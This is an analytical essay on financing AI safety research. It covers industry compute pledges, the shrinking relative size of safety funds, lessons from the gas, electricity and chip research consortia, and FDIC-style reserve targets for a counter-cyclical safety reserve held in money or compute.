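The Genesis Mission is an American government programme that applies AI to scientific research. President Donald Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy oversees it. On 8 October 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) presented a package of new science projects that included $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools from eleven companies, for use by more than 15 federal agencies.

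The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* lists each firm's pledge. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. AMP and Emerald AI promised $100 million each, and AWS, Armada, Crusoe and Micron promised $50 million each.

The White House did not say how long delivery would take, how the total would be divided among the agencies or how the credits were valued. Without a delivery period, the $2.4 billion total is hard to compare with other commitments. Spread over three years, it would be $800 million a year. Over ten years, it would be $240 million a year, just under five times Nvidia's yearly payment for British safety research. AWS gave more detail about its share. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that AWS will provide "up to"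 $50 million over three years, and that researchers will submit proposals for it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the companies behind the AI Safety Fund, are on this list. Together they promised $500 million to science in general, about fifty times the $10 million figure for the whole safety fund, to which others also contributed. These companies can evidently provide large amounts of computing for a shared purpose when they want to.

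The comparison exaggerates the difference in generosity, though. A $1 million credit may cost the company much less than that, particularly if the chips would otherwise stand idle. Giving credits to federal agencies can also be good for business: AWS will apply its credits to contracts the agencies already hold, which gives the agencies a reason to remain customers. Companies had other reasons to take part, too. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* notes that large teams applying for one $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private partner. A developer that gives cash to an independent safety researcher gets much less in return.

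The Genesis pledges also coincided with public events. In July, at the first Genesis Mission summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments to the same group of agencies and companies. The $2.4 billion came at another summit less than three months later. As with the Alignment Project, the government obtained more by inviting companies to make announcements, but fewer may volunteer when they have bad news for their shareholders.

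### How a fixed sum shrinks

Sums that looked substantial in 2023 are now tiny relative to the AI industry because it has grown so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | $10 million as a share of it |
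|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | $433 million | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | 0.1% |
| A full year at that rate | Nearly $40 billion | 0.025% |

The AI Safety Fund would have needed about $920 million in late 2026 to match its original size relative to this company's yearly spending. Newer contributions are also small relative to company spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is about 0.015% of that.

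Nvidia's pledge will also shrink relative to the industry's spending on compute, because it stays at $50 million a year. If that spending only doubled each year, the fifth payment would be a sixteenth as large a share of it as the first. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, but that can't last for the whole pledge, since four more years of it would bring the company's yearly bill to around $10 trillion.

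A shrinking share is not always a problem. The Llama 2 experiment would still cost a few hundred dollars if Anthropic spent ten times as much on chips, and researchers' salaries do not quadruple every year. The share matters more for work that has to keep up with the leading models, such as testing agents on tasks that take days or checking whether a method that works on small models also works on large ones. It also matters if one thinks safety research should keep pace with capability research, which gets more expensive each year.

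The AI Safety Fund's applications give some reason for caution about matching the industry's growth. Giving each of the roughly 100 applicants in its last round the average grant would have cost around $45 million. That is far more than the fund had, so it probably turned away some good work, but it is only about a twentieth of the $920 million that would have restored the fund's relative size. A larger fund would attract more applicants, and they might ask for bigger grants, but a pool that grew as fast as Anthropic's spending could soon have more money than good projects to support.

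### Shared donors and missing rules

The pools share many of their donors, so being able to apply to several gives researchers less protection than it seems to against losing a funder, as those who depended on the FTX Future Fund did. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences all contribute to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences' grants also determine which new outside researchers can use the Center for AI Safety's cluster. If one of these donors stopped giving, two or three of a researcher's options could shrink at once. A slump in AI would put pressure on all the developers together, leaving governments and charitable funders to make up the difference.

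Each organiser could add a simple rule without rebuilding its pool. The Forum could ask its members for a yearly payment tied to their compute spending. The UK AI Security Institute could save a tenth of every new contribution to spend in years when company donations fall. Nvidia could put next year's $50 million into a separate account a year early, so that a sudden fall in its income would not immediately stop the research. None of them has announced such a rule.

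A short search found no counter-cyclical AI safety fund in operation, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out or to establish whether anyone has published a proposal for one. Some donors may follow such a policy without advertising it. A foundation with an endowment can draw on its investments when companies cut back, with no need for a published formula. But researchers can't plan around a policy they don't know about, and the foundation can change it.

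## How have shared research funds fared in other industries?

Other industries have run shared research funds far larger than any pool for AI safety, with written rules about who pays. Three American funds, for natural gas, electricity and computer chips, each had roughly $200 million or more a year to spend at its peak. In the 1990s, competition shrank the gas and electricity funds, and the chip fund lost its government money. None of the three is known to have set money aside for a downturn, so they are better evidence about how to get companies to pay than about when to spend.

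### A surcharge on gas

In 1976, after years of shortages, the natural gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) at the urging of its federal regulator. GRI paid laboratories and universities to do research. From 1978, its member pipelines funded this with a small charge on each unit of gas they carried. The regulator, now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approved the budget and the surcharge every year. In 1992, a surcharge of 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet supported a $200 million budget (Crow, 1992, *Funding for Gas Research*).

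Pipelines could choose whether to join, but members' customers had to pay a surcharge. FERC, which set the price of carrying gas, let members add the surcharge to that price, so membership cost a pipeline almost nothing.

That changed when customers could shop around. Suppose a pipeline may charge at most 30 cents to carry a unit of gas, plus 1.5 cents for GRI, and a customer finds another pipeline offering 28 cents. The first pipeline has to match that price. But it still owes GRI the 1.5 cents, because each member owed a fixed amount each year whether or not it collected the money from customers. It keeps 26.5 cents, while a rival outside GRI keeps all 28.

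Two pipelines, ANR and United Gas, resigned, and others threatened to follow. GRI responded by proposing a new research surcharge tied to the market (Oil & Gas Journal, *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market*). From 1993, a pipeline that gave a discount could take it out of GRI's share first. In the example, a price of 31 cents would leave GRI 1 cent, and a price of 30 cents, a discount of just under 5%, would leave it nothing. GRI expected to lose $43 million in the first year and made up the difference with a new charge on customers who reserved guaranteed capacity.

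This rule did adjust to commercial conditions, but payments fell as competition increased, whereas payments into a shared safety reserve should rise. It also moved the cost onto "captive" customers, who had no other pipeline they could use. State agencies from California and Ohio challenged it on behalf of household consumers and lost in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (D.C. Circuit, 1994). The judges thought it hardly mattered whether the surcharge was actually costing the pipelines money, because some had already left, more might, and FERC could reasonably conclude that captive customers were better off paying more than losing the research. Members who are free to leave can evidently get a contribution rule changed without proving that it hurts them.

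### The end of the surcharge

In *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), the US energy regulator FERC proposed a charge that no pipeline could discount or avoid, whether or not it belonged to the Gas Research Institute (GRI). The charge would fund only "core" research with widely shared benefits, such as work on safety, the environment and basic science. GRI classified about $90 million of its 1997 projects as core. Research that mainly helped one part of the industry would depend on voluntary payments.

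William Hogan, a professor who sat on the Gas Research Institute's board but spoke for himself, told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that voluntary payment would fail because companies would free-ride. AI developers may do the same with one another's safety research.

The proposal met too much opposition, and in 1998 the parties agreed to phase out the surcharge instead. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) gives the amounts.

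| Year | Industry funding for GRI | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million | All projects |
| 1999 | $132 million | All projects |
| 2000 | $98 million | All projects |
| 2001 | Up to $70 million | Core projects only |
| 2002 to 2004 | $60 million a year | Core projects only |
| From 2005 | No surcharge | Voluntary payments only |

In 2000 GRI combined with another research body to form the Gas Technology Institute. As the surcharge ran out, the new institute asked for another that would raise $48 million a year for five years. Its plan would have kept unspent money in an interest-bearing account, the closest any of these funds came to a reserve. Gas producers and industrial users objected that they had agreed to seven more years of payments in return for a promise that the surcharge would then end. FERC agreed and rejected the request in its *Order on Application for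 Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004).

### Electricity companies cut early

Electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and funded it through voluntary contributions. Most of the companies were local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover research spending from their customers.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how research funding changed as electricity markets began to open (*Federal Research*, 1996). One of its directors presented the findings again in *Electric Utility Restructuring* (Rezendes, 1998), which reports that contributions to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, after adjusting for inflation. Of the 80 companies the auditors contacted, 12 left EPRI in that period, and most of the others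 stayed but paid less.

The companies did this before they faced much of the new competition. Congress had encouraged competition in the wholesale market in 1992, but FERC did not order utilities to open their transmission lines until April 1996. In early 1998, households and businesses in the states that had passed reforms were only starting to choose their suppliers. Research managers told the auditors that their companies were cutting costs to prepare for competition. A fund that tracked only its members' current revenue could have missed the danger until it had already lost their contributions.

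Utilities cut their total research spending by about a third between 1993 and 1996. The savings can't have been large, since this spending averaged only about 0.3% of revenue in 1994. They moved what remained towards private projects that would pay off quickly, and shared and long-term work suffered most.

Other funders did not fill the gap. The Department of Energy's budget for electricity research fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, mainly because Congress was trying to reduce federal spending. Seven of the 11 large state programmes the auditors reviewed also shrank, partly because they too relied on money from utilities.

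Some managers and officials suggested a small national charge on all electricity entering the transmission network, which no supplier could avoid. Many research managers disliked any new charge but thought this one would be fairer than letting some competitors pay nothing.

### Dues and government money for chipmakers

Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH in 1987, three years after Congress loosened antitrust law for joint research. Japanese companies were taking much of their market, and the members wanted better ways to make chips. The Department of Defense provided up to $100 million a year, about half the budget.

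Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year.

| Yearly chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

Small companies complained about the $1 million minimum. It would also have hurt them in a slump, since a member whose sales fell from $100 million to $50 million would still have owed $1 million, twice as large a share of its sales. In a boom, the maximum meant that a member whose sales grew from $1.5 billion to $3 billion paid nothing extra. These limits made SEMATECH's income steadier but kept it from growing with its largest members' sales.

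SEMATECH members had to give two years' notice before leaving. Three had left by early 1993, complaining that it had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving grants to equipment makers instead. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget.

The remaining members evidently found SEMATECH worth the money. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. When federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, the members kept paying, and paid more than before. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang write that the one certain finding about SEMATECH is that a substantial portion of its members must have thought it worth having. But American chipmakers were recovering strongly in the 1990s,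 so we don't know whether members would have been as willing to pay in a slump.

### Did the members cut their own research?

Members of a shared fund may cut their own research to pay their dues. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested whether SEMATECH raised its members' total research spending, by committing them to research they would otherwise have left to others, or lowered it, by saving them from duplicating each other's work.

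Irwin and Klenow used financial data on 71 American companies classified as chipmakers, from 1970 to 1993. Six of these were members of SEMATECH. Several of the other founders, such as IBM, were missing from the data because chips were not their main business. For each company and year, Irwin and Klenow calculated research spending, including SEMATECH dues, as a percentage of sales. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each company's usual level of research, its spending the year before, its age and conditions in the industry that year.

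The members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. The average among non-members rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After the adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year. That spending included dues, so the members' in-house research must have fallen by more.

Their model shows how this could happen without any loss of knowledge:

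useful research = own research + θ × 2 × all members' dues

Here θ is the amount of its own research that a member can replace with one dollar of SEMATECH's, and the 2 reflects the government's matching money. With 14 equal members each paying 1% of sales, SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, a member can cut its own research by 2.8% of sales and know as much as before. After dues of 1%, its total spending falls by 1.8% of sales.

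The estimated fall of 1.4% corresponds to a θ of about 0.086, which means each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. Total research spending would have fallen slightly, even counting the government's share.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members of SEMATECH how membership had affected their research spending, but only five replied. Two said it had let them spend less in total. The other three reported no effect on the total, which means their dues came out of an unchanged research budget and left less for research of their own.

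### Objections to the estimate

Companies chose whether to join SEMATECH, and those that joined might have developed differently from non-members even without it. Irwin and Klenow's adjustments account for lasting differences between companies, but not for everything that might have changed after 1987. If SEMATECH also affected non-members, comparing the two groups measures only the difference between its effects on each.

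Flamm and Wang found more basic problems. Twelve of the 71 companies did not directly make or design chips, and many others made only simple or specialised ones. All six members were among 11 large manufacturers with a broad range of products, so most of the comparison group was a poor match. When Flamm and Wang looked only at manufacturers of this kind, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether there was any effect.

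They also obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In their rerun, the effect was close to zero when they weighted every company equally, and about 1.5% of sales when they gave larger companies more weight. The estimate was still very uncertain after they added 46 companies and five more years of data.

Another objection is that SEMATECH's research may not have replaced research its members would have done themselves. Suppose two companies each want to develop a product that would earn $90 million. Each product requires $40 million of its own research, plus $60 million of groundwork that the companies could share. Neither will proceed alone, because it would spend $100 million to earn $90 million. If they split the groundwork, each spends $70 million and makes a profit. Sharing would then lead to $140 million of research that neither company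 would otherwise have done.

Flamm and Wang still concluded, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, which seems a fair reading of weak evidence. The $300 million figure is too unreliable to predict how AI developers would behave. Whether a cut does harm also depends on what members stop doing. Little is lost if four developers share one test instead of each building the same one, but a shared fund may not be able to replace research that needs a developer's own unreleased model.

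### Why the chip fund lasted longer

None of the three funds was compulsory for the companies in it. Customers of GRI's members had to pay its surcharge, but the members could leave, and FERC's plan to include every pipeline failed. We therefore can't infer from these cases how a compulsory levy on all developers would work.

Companies' ability to pass on the cost explains much of what happened to GRI and EPRI. Companies supported both while regulators let them charge customers for the research, and began to withdraw once customers could switch suppliers or would soon be able to. No regulator guaranteed that chipmakers would recover their SEMATECH dues. They paid because they expected the research to improve their own factories and, at first, because the government matched their contributions.

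SEMATECH also gave its members early access to new equipment. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. After protests, SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. GRI set out to benefit all gas consumers, which gave any one pipeline little reason to pay. A safety reserve could offer members early access to new tests, but delaying news of a dangerous flaw would leave people using non-members' models exposed to it for longer.

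Narrow, practical aims also helped. One of SEMATECH's first priorities was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, and members could see whether the results improved their production. Test protocols and monitoring tools for AI might similarly keep members paying. Long-term research on controlling future systems looks more like the work that electricity companies dropped first. FERC evidently thought safety research was among the work least likely to survive on voluntary payments, since it wanted to make those payments compulsory.

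### Where the comparison with AI fails

These industries changed much more slowly than AI. GRI had seven years to wind down its surcharge, and SEMATECH had two years' notice to plan for a member's departure. An AI developer may release several generations of models in two years. Fixed limits would also go out of date quickly. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would be about $163 million, more than ten times SEMATECH's annual maximum.

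AI developers also have no regulator that sets their prices and could add a research surcharge to customers' bills. A chipmaker that used SEMATECH's results could expect to make better chips at lower cost, while a developer that adopts a safety finding may get a slower or more expensive product. SEMATECH's members competed with one another but shared an interest in catching up with Japan, whereas the leading AI developers see one another as their main rivals.

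The largest difference may be that safety research on the most advanced AI models needs the same chips, and often the same people, that developers are using to build the next ones. Research for GRI took up no pipeline space, and paying EPRI did not reduce the electricity a utility could sell. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members, for between six months and two and a half years, and executives at smaller chipmakers said they could not spare their best engineers for that long. But SEMATECH had its own site in Texas and did not need its members' production lines.

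## How large should a reserve be, and should it hold money or compute?

The research funds for gas, electricity and chips collected money and could generally buy what they needed with it. But a safety reserve might have plenty of money in a year when few chips are available to rent, so its members have to decide whether to hold money or compute, as well as how much.

The best-known proposals for how much to devote to safety research set a minimum share of a developer's yearly budget or compute, and a developer could meet any of them without saving anything. They can help members choose which research programme a reserve should protect, but working out how much to save for a slump takes a separate calculation. American deposit insurers have decades of experience with this kind of calculation.

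### Proposed shares for safety

In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, convened by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023).

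Bengio and his co-authors made a similar appeal that month in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published the following year. In their view, safety and ethical use should get no less than a third of AI R&D spending, a share they describe as comparable to what capabilities receive. They argue that many technical problems in making AI safe remain open, and that until researchers solve them, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks.

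The dollar value of a third depends on what counts as R&D. Epoch AI estimates, partly from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. A third of the R&D compute spending is about $1.4 billion. If all the staff and other costs also counted as R&D, a third would be about $2.3 billion.

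A developer could also choose a much narrower base. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, data generation and other research. A third of "training" could therefore mean about $1.7 billion if the term covers all R&D compute, or about $170 million if it covers only those final runs.

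In August 2026, a forecasting non-profit proposed making a share compulsory. Under the plan in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government would require developers to use a minimum share of all their compute for safety research that they publish, or to donate that compute to safety non-profits. The plan has four steps:

1. The government sets the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spend it all on capabilities.
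2. Outside auditors with extensive access to each company check how it uses the compute.
3. The government adjusts the rules until the compute produces safety progress without too much capability progress.
4. The minimum then rises to about 25%.

The group recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5% to 20% in the meantime. In the full version, developers would also have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave 5% for capability research. The main aim is to slow that research, and the safety minimum would direct some of the freed chips to safety work.

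The AI Futures Project's plan would give safety five times as much compute as capabilities. This is a much bigger change than giving safety a third of R&D compute, which could still leave capability research with twice as much as safety. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For a company like that, a third of R&D compute is about 17% of all compute.

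Even the opening 5% would be far larger than today's pools. Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading American developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. Five per cent of that is equivalent to about 306,000 H100s. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety lends researchers 256 older chips.

None of these shares creates a reserve, because safety compute would still shrink whenever a developer's total compute did. Donating the compute to a non-profit would not help, since the non-profit could not save the chip-hours for later either.

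The AI Futures Project also criticizes a constant share because most of the extra time it provides comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable models can help with the research, which is a reason to keep some resources in reserve. Members persuaded by Gan's case for doing safety work early would want a smaller reserve and more spending now.

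### How deposit insurance sets its target

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors when an American bank fails. Banks pay for this through regular charges called assessments, which build up in a fund. The FDIC judges the fund's size by a simple ratio:

reserve ratio = fund balance ÷ insured deposits

Bank failures come in waves, and they cost the FDIC's deposit insurance fund most when the surviving banks are least able to pay into it. The FDIC therefore has the same reason as a safety reserve to collect money in good years.

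For much of its history, the FDIC charged banks less in good times than in bad. By 1936, two years after it opened, banks were already asking for lower charges. From 1950 it credited them with 60% of the premiums left after its losses and running costs, so they paid least when few banks were failing. In 1996 Congress barred it from charging healthy banks while its insurance fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. More than 90% of banks then paid nothing for a decade, most of it prosperous. FDIC Quarterly (2010) notes that the American Bankers Association, a trade group, had promoted that rule.

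At the end of 2007 the fund held about $52 billion, or 1.22% of insured deposits. Over the next two years 165 banks failed. FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the agency's history of the crisis, describes how the agency tried to keep the balance above zero with a special charge of $5.5 billion in June 2009. Banks as a group lost $3.7 billion that quarter. The fund still ended the year at minus $20.9 billion, and assessments for the year came to more than 140% of the industry's net income.

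The FDIC still had cash when its balance was negative, because it subtracts the expected cost of future failures from the balance. At the end of 2009, that expected cost was $44 billion. But the FDIC's cash and other liquid assets had fallen from $53 billion to under $30 billion in the year to June 2009, and it projected a shortage from early 2010. It therefore made banks pay their assessments through 2012 in advance, and collected $45.7 billion on 30 December 2009.

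The FDIC preferred prepayment to another special charge because banks had plenty of cash but poor profits. A special charge reduces a bank's profit at once, whereas a bank can record a prepayment as an asset and spread the cost over the quarters it covers. If the FDIC had borrowed from the Treasury, the banks would eventually have had to cover the interest. The banks' trade groups supported the plan, and the fund's month-end liquid assets never fell below $34 billion during the rest of the crisis.

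Members of a safety reserve could agree to something similar. It would suit a developer with a large cash balance and falling profits, but not one that had run out of cash. It would also be harder to enforce, because members of a voluntary reserve might leave, whereas the FDIC could compel banks to pay.

A safety reserve's managers could also copy the way the FDIC counts future losses. If they hold $600 million but have already promised researchers $400 million for work beyond the programme's normal budget, they have only $200 million left to protect that budget in a slump.

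### Where the 2% target came from

After the crisis, FDIC staff calculated how large the fund should have been. They simulated a fund that invested its balance in government securities, using the actual deposits and losses for each year from 1950 to 2010. They then looked for the constant charge that would have kept the balance above zero through both of the period's banking crises.

| Policy in the simulation | Charge per $100 of deposits | Ratio before the 1980s crisis | Ratio before the 2008 crisis |
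|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing to banks | 7.44 cents | 2.48% | 2.03% |
| Cut charges by 25% once the ratio reaches 2%, and by 50% at 2.5% | 8.47 cents before cuts | 2.31% | 2.01% |
| Return everything above 1.5% | 21.96 cents before refunds | 1.50% | 1.50% |

If the FDIC had capped the fund at 1.5%, it would have needed a charge almost three times as high. Banks would have received large refunds in good years and none in a crisis, so their payments would have been strongly pro-cyclical. Gradual cuts to the charge kept the fund from growing without limit and required a starting charge only slightly higher than if nothing were returned.

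The FDIC set a target reserve ratio of 2% for its insurance fund for 2011 and kept it every year through 2025. Felton (2025) recommends the same target for 2026 in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* and notes that the fund has never reached it. In June 2025, the fund held $145.3 billion, a ratio of 1.36%. By law, the FDIC's board must consider letting the target rise in good times and fall in bad ones, but it has kept 2% as a long-term minimum.

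History is an uncertain guide to such a target. GAO's *Reserve Ratio* (1995) found no scientific way to determine the right level. Three years later Sheehan (1998), an FDIC economist, calculated that a required ratio of 1.25% would be enough with a charge of 23 cents per $100, provided past losses were a good guide to future ones. The fund's fall below zero in 2009 doesn't prove his model wrong, because most banks had paid nothing for ten years instead of 23 cents. The target would have been much higher if the later simulation had included the losses that other agencies covered in the savings and loan crisis.

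The banks' trade group suspects that the FDIC's 2% reserve target is too high. Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026), in *Is the FDIC’s 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?*, note that the FDIC set aside $102.6 billion for losses between early 2008 and early 2010, while banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 eventually cost it about $69 billion. They want the agency to rerun its simulation with the final losses, and they warn that too large a fund makes banks pay for failures that may never happen. But they acknowledge that final losses may understate how bad things looked during the crisis. That seems a good reason to keep some margin, because managers have to make commitments before they know how a crisis will end.

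In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting banks' assessments by $4 billion a year, or roughly a third (Hill, 2026, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*). It cited the financial health of its deposit insurance fund (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*), although the fund's reserve ratio had been only 1.43% in the first quarter. Members of a safety reserve would probably ask for similar cuts if it went several years without a slump.

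### Calculating a target for a safety reserve

AI safety has no sixty-year record of slumps to simulate. Members would instead have to agree on how bad a slump they want to prepare for, and then calculate how much money would carry their programme through it. Leaving out interest, the calculation is:

target reserve = years of slump × (yearly cost of the programme − yearly contributions during the slump)

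Suppose the programme costs $600 million a year, and members want to protect it through two years in which contributions cover only half the cost. They need a reserve of 2 × ($600 million − $300 million), or $600 million.

| | First slump year | Second slump year |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at the start | $600 million | $300 million |
| Paid in | $300 million | $300 million |
| Paid out | $600 million | $600 million |
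| Reserve at the end | $300 million | $0 |

If the slump lasted a third year, the programme would have to shrink by half. Covering all three years would take a reserve of $900 million, as would covering a two-year slump in which contributions met only a quarter of the cost.

The reserve target also depends on chip prices. Suppose $400 million of the yearly cost is for compute and $200 million is for staff. If chip prices rose by 30%, the same programme would cost $720 million a year, and the target would be $840 million. If chip prices halved, the programme would cost $400 million, and the target would be $200 million.

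Members could set the target at one year of planned spending instead of a fixed $600 million, so that it grows with the programme. The FDIC uses a ratio of its fund to insured deposits for a similar reason. The fund grew between 1996 and 2006, but insured deposits grew faster, so the ratio fell from 1.33% to 1.21%.

Building up the reserve takes time. If members paid in $750 million a year during a boom and the programme spent $600 million of it, saving $600 million would take four years. If the boom ended after two years, the reserve would hold $300 million, enough to keep spending at $450 million a year through the slump. Members who expect a slump soon might therefore make a large first payment instead of relying on yearly savings.

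The target depends most on the size of the programme. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter rate add up to about $90 billion a year, and the $600 million programme would cost less than 0.7% of that. A programme equal to the AI Futures Project's opening 5% would cost $4.5 billion a year, and one equal to 25% would cost $22.5 billion. In either case, preparing for the same two-year slump would take a reserve equal to one year's cost. Members may disagree about the target because they want different amounts of safety research.

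### Money, chips and claims on chips

Chip prices affect the target, but that is a weak reason to hold compute instead of money. No one can save this year's chip-hours for next year, and storing the chips themselves is a poor investment. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, chips stored for two years would provide about 59% of the computing that the same money could buy new, and chips stored for four years would provide about 35%.

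Cash benefits from the same trend, but not reliably. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A fund that had held cash could therefore rent about 23% fewer hours.

As a middle ground between holding cash and owning chips, a reserve can hold several kinds of claim on future computing. Existing pools already use cloud credits and rented machines, but no known AI safety pool has tried options or a right to interrupt its members' work, so the comparison below is based on how such contracts usually work.

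| What the reserve holds | Cost in advance | Reliability when chips are scarce | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount, though it earns interest | Poor if prices jump or no one has chips to rent | Buys less when chip prices rise |
| Prepaid credits | The full amount, perhaps at a discount | Depends on whether the provider has spare chips | May expire, or become worthless if the provider fails |
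| Reserved capacity | Regular payments, whether or not researchers use the chips | Good | Unused hours disappear, and the chips become outdated |
| Option to buy at a set price | A smaller fee | Good, if the seller has to keep chips available | The fee is gone if the fund doesn't use the option |
| Right to interrupt a member's work | Little or no cash, but members bear the disruption | Good, if the member complies | Low while the member keeps renewing its chips |

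Suppose a fund expects to need 10 million chip-hours next year and the price today is $5 an hour. It could keep cash, reserve the hours at today's price, or pay 50 cents an hour for an option to buy them at $5.

| | Total cost if the price falls to $3 | Total cost if the price rises to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $30 million | $80 million |
| Reserved capacity | $50 million | $50 million |
| Option | $35 million | $55 million |

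The option protects the fund from most of the price rise and lets it benefit from a fall. It would be a bad deal if the seller charged $2 an hour for it, and sellers will charge most when they expect a shortage. Prepaid credits in dollars would buy the same amount of compute as cash whether prices rose or fell, unless the provider gave a discount or guaranteed the price.

Credits, reservations and options all depend on the provider staying in business. A slump that cut members' contributions could also bankrupt a heavily indebted cloud company. The fund might then have to wait with the company's other creditors for whatever they could recover. Spreading the contracts over several providers would help, but not much if all of them served the same few AI developers.

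A reserve with the right to interrupt members' commercial work doesn't need to find spare chips, because it can claim chips the members are already using. If a member ran 100,000 chips and the reserve could claim 2% of them for 30 days, researchers would get 1.44 million chip-hours. The reserve would also get access to newer chips as the member replaced its old ones for its own reasons.

But researchers would want to use this right just when the member had the most to lose, and OpenAI's managers usually refused extra chips even to their own Superalignment team. The contract would need to say how much notice researchers must give, which work they may interrupt and what a member pays if it refuses. Pausing a training run delays a product, while cutting off customers could break the member's contracts with them.

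Members may not be free to hand over the chips, either. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. They would have to make sure their rental contracts allow outsiders to use the chips, or run the outsiders' experiments themselves.

Cash should probably make up most of the reserve, since it can pay salaries and doesn't tie the fund to one provider or type of chip. The fund could add options or interruption rights for a boom, when money alone may not secure any chips. In the $600 million programme, $400 million would buy 80 million chip-hours at $5 each. Options on half of those hours, at 50 cents an hour, would cost $20 million a year.

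### Is compute the real shortage?

More compute would not help much if safety research were limited mainly by a shortage of skilled researchers, access to the newest models or good ideas. No one appears to have measured which shortage matters most, and the evidence is mixed.

The Superalignment team is the clearest case of a compute shortage because it already had researchers and access to OpenAI's models. The AI Futures Project also argues that some kinds of safety research need a lot of compute, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run. Denain and Wu's figures support this indirectly. If about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, research on leading models can evidently use a lot of compute before the final training run begins.

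Other work, such as the Llama 2 experiment, needs little compute. Funding every applicant in the AI Safety Fund's last round would have cost about $45 million, a hundredth of what 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending would provide. Developers' own teams could use much of the difference, but outside researchers would probably need years to expand enough to use the rest.

If the $200 million for staff in the example pays for 400 people at $500,000 each, the 80 million chip-hours would let each person run about 23 chips all year. If the fund could find only 200 suitable people, each would have about 46 chips, and the extra 23 might add little.

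Ideas may be even harder to buy. Bengio and his co-authors write that some problems may require breakthroughs, and that no one knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Extra chips let researchers test more ideas but don't guarantee that any will work.

Members decide whether to give access to unreleased models, and could promise it on top of the money they contribute. Compulsory publication might make this harder because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, companies may keep their production code out of experiments they have to publish.

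These shortages weaken the case for holding compute more than the case for holding money, because money can also train and pay researchers. Training takes years, so research groups would benefit more from steady funding than from a sudden increase. Members could learn which shortage matters more by letting grant winners choose between cash and chip-hours of equal value. If most chose cash even when chips were hard to rent, compute would probably not be their main problem.

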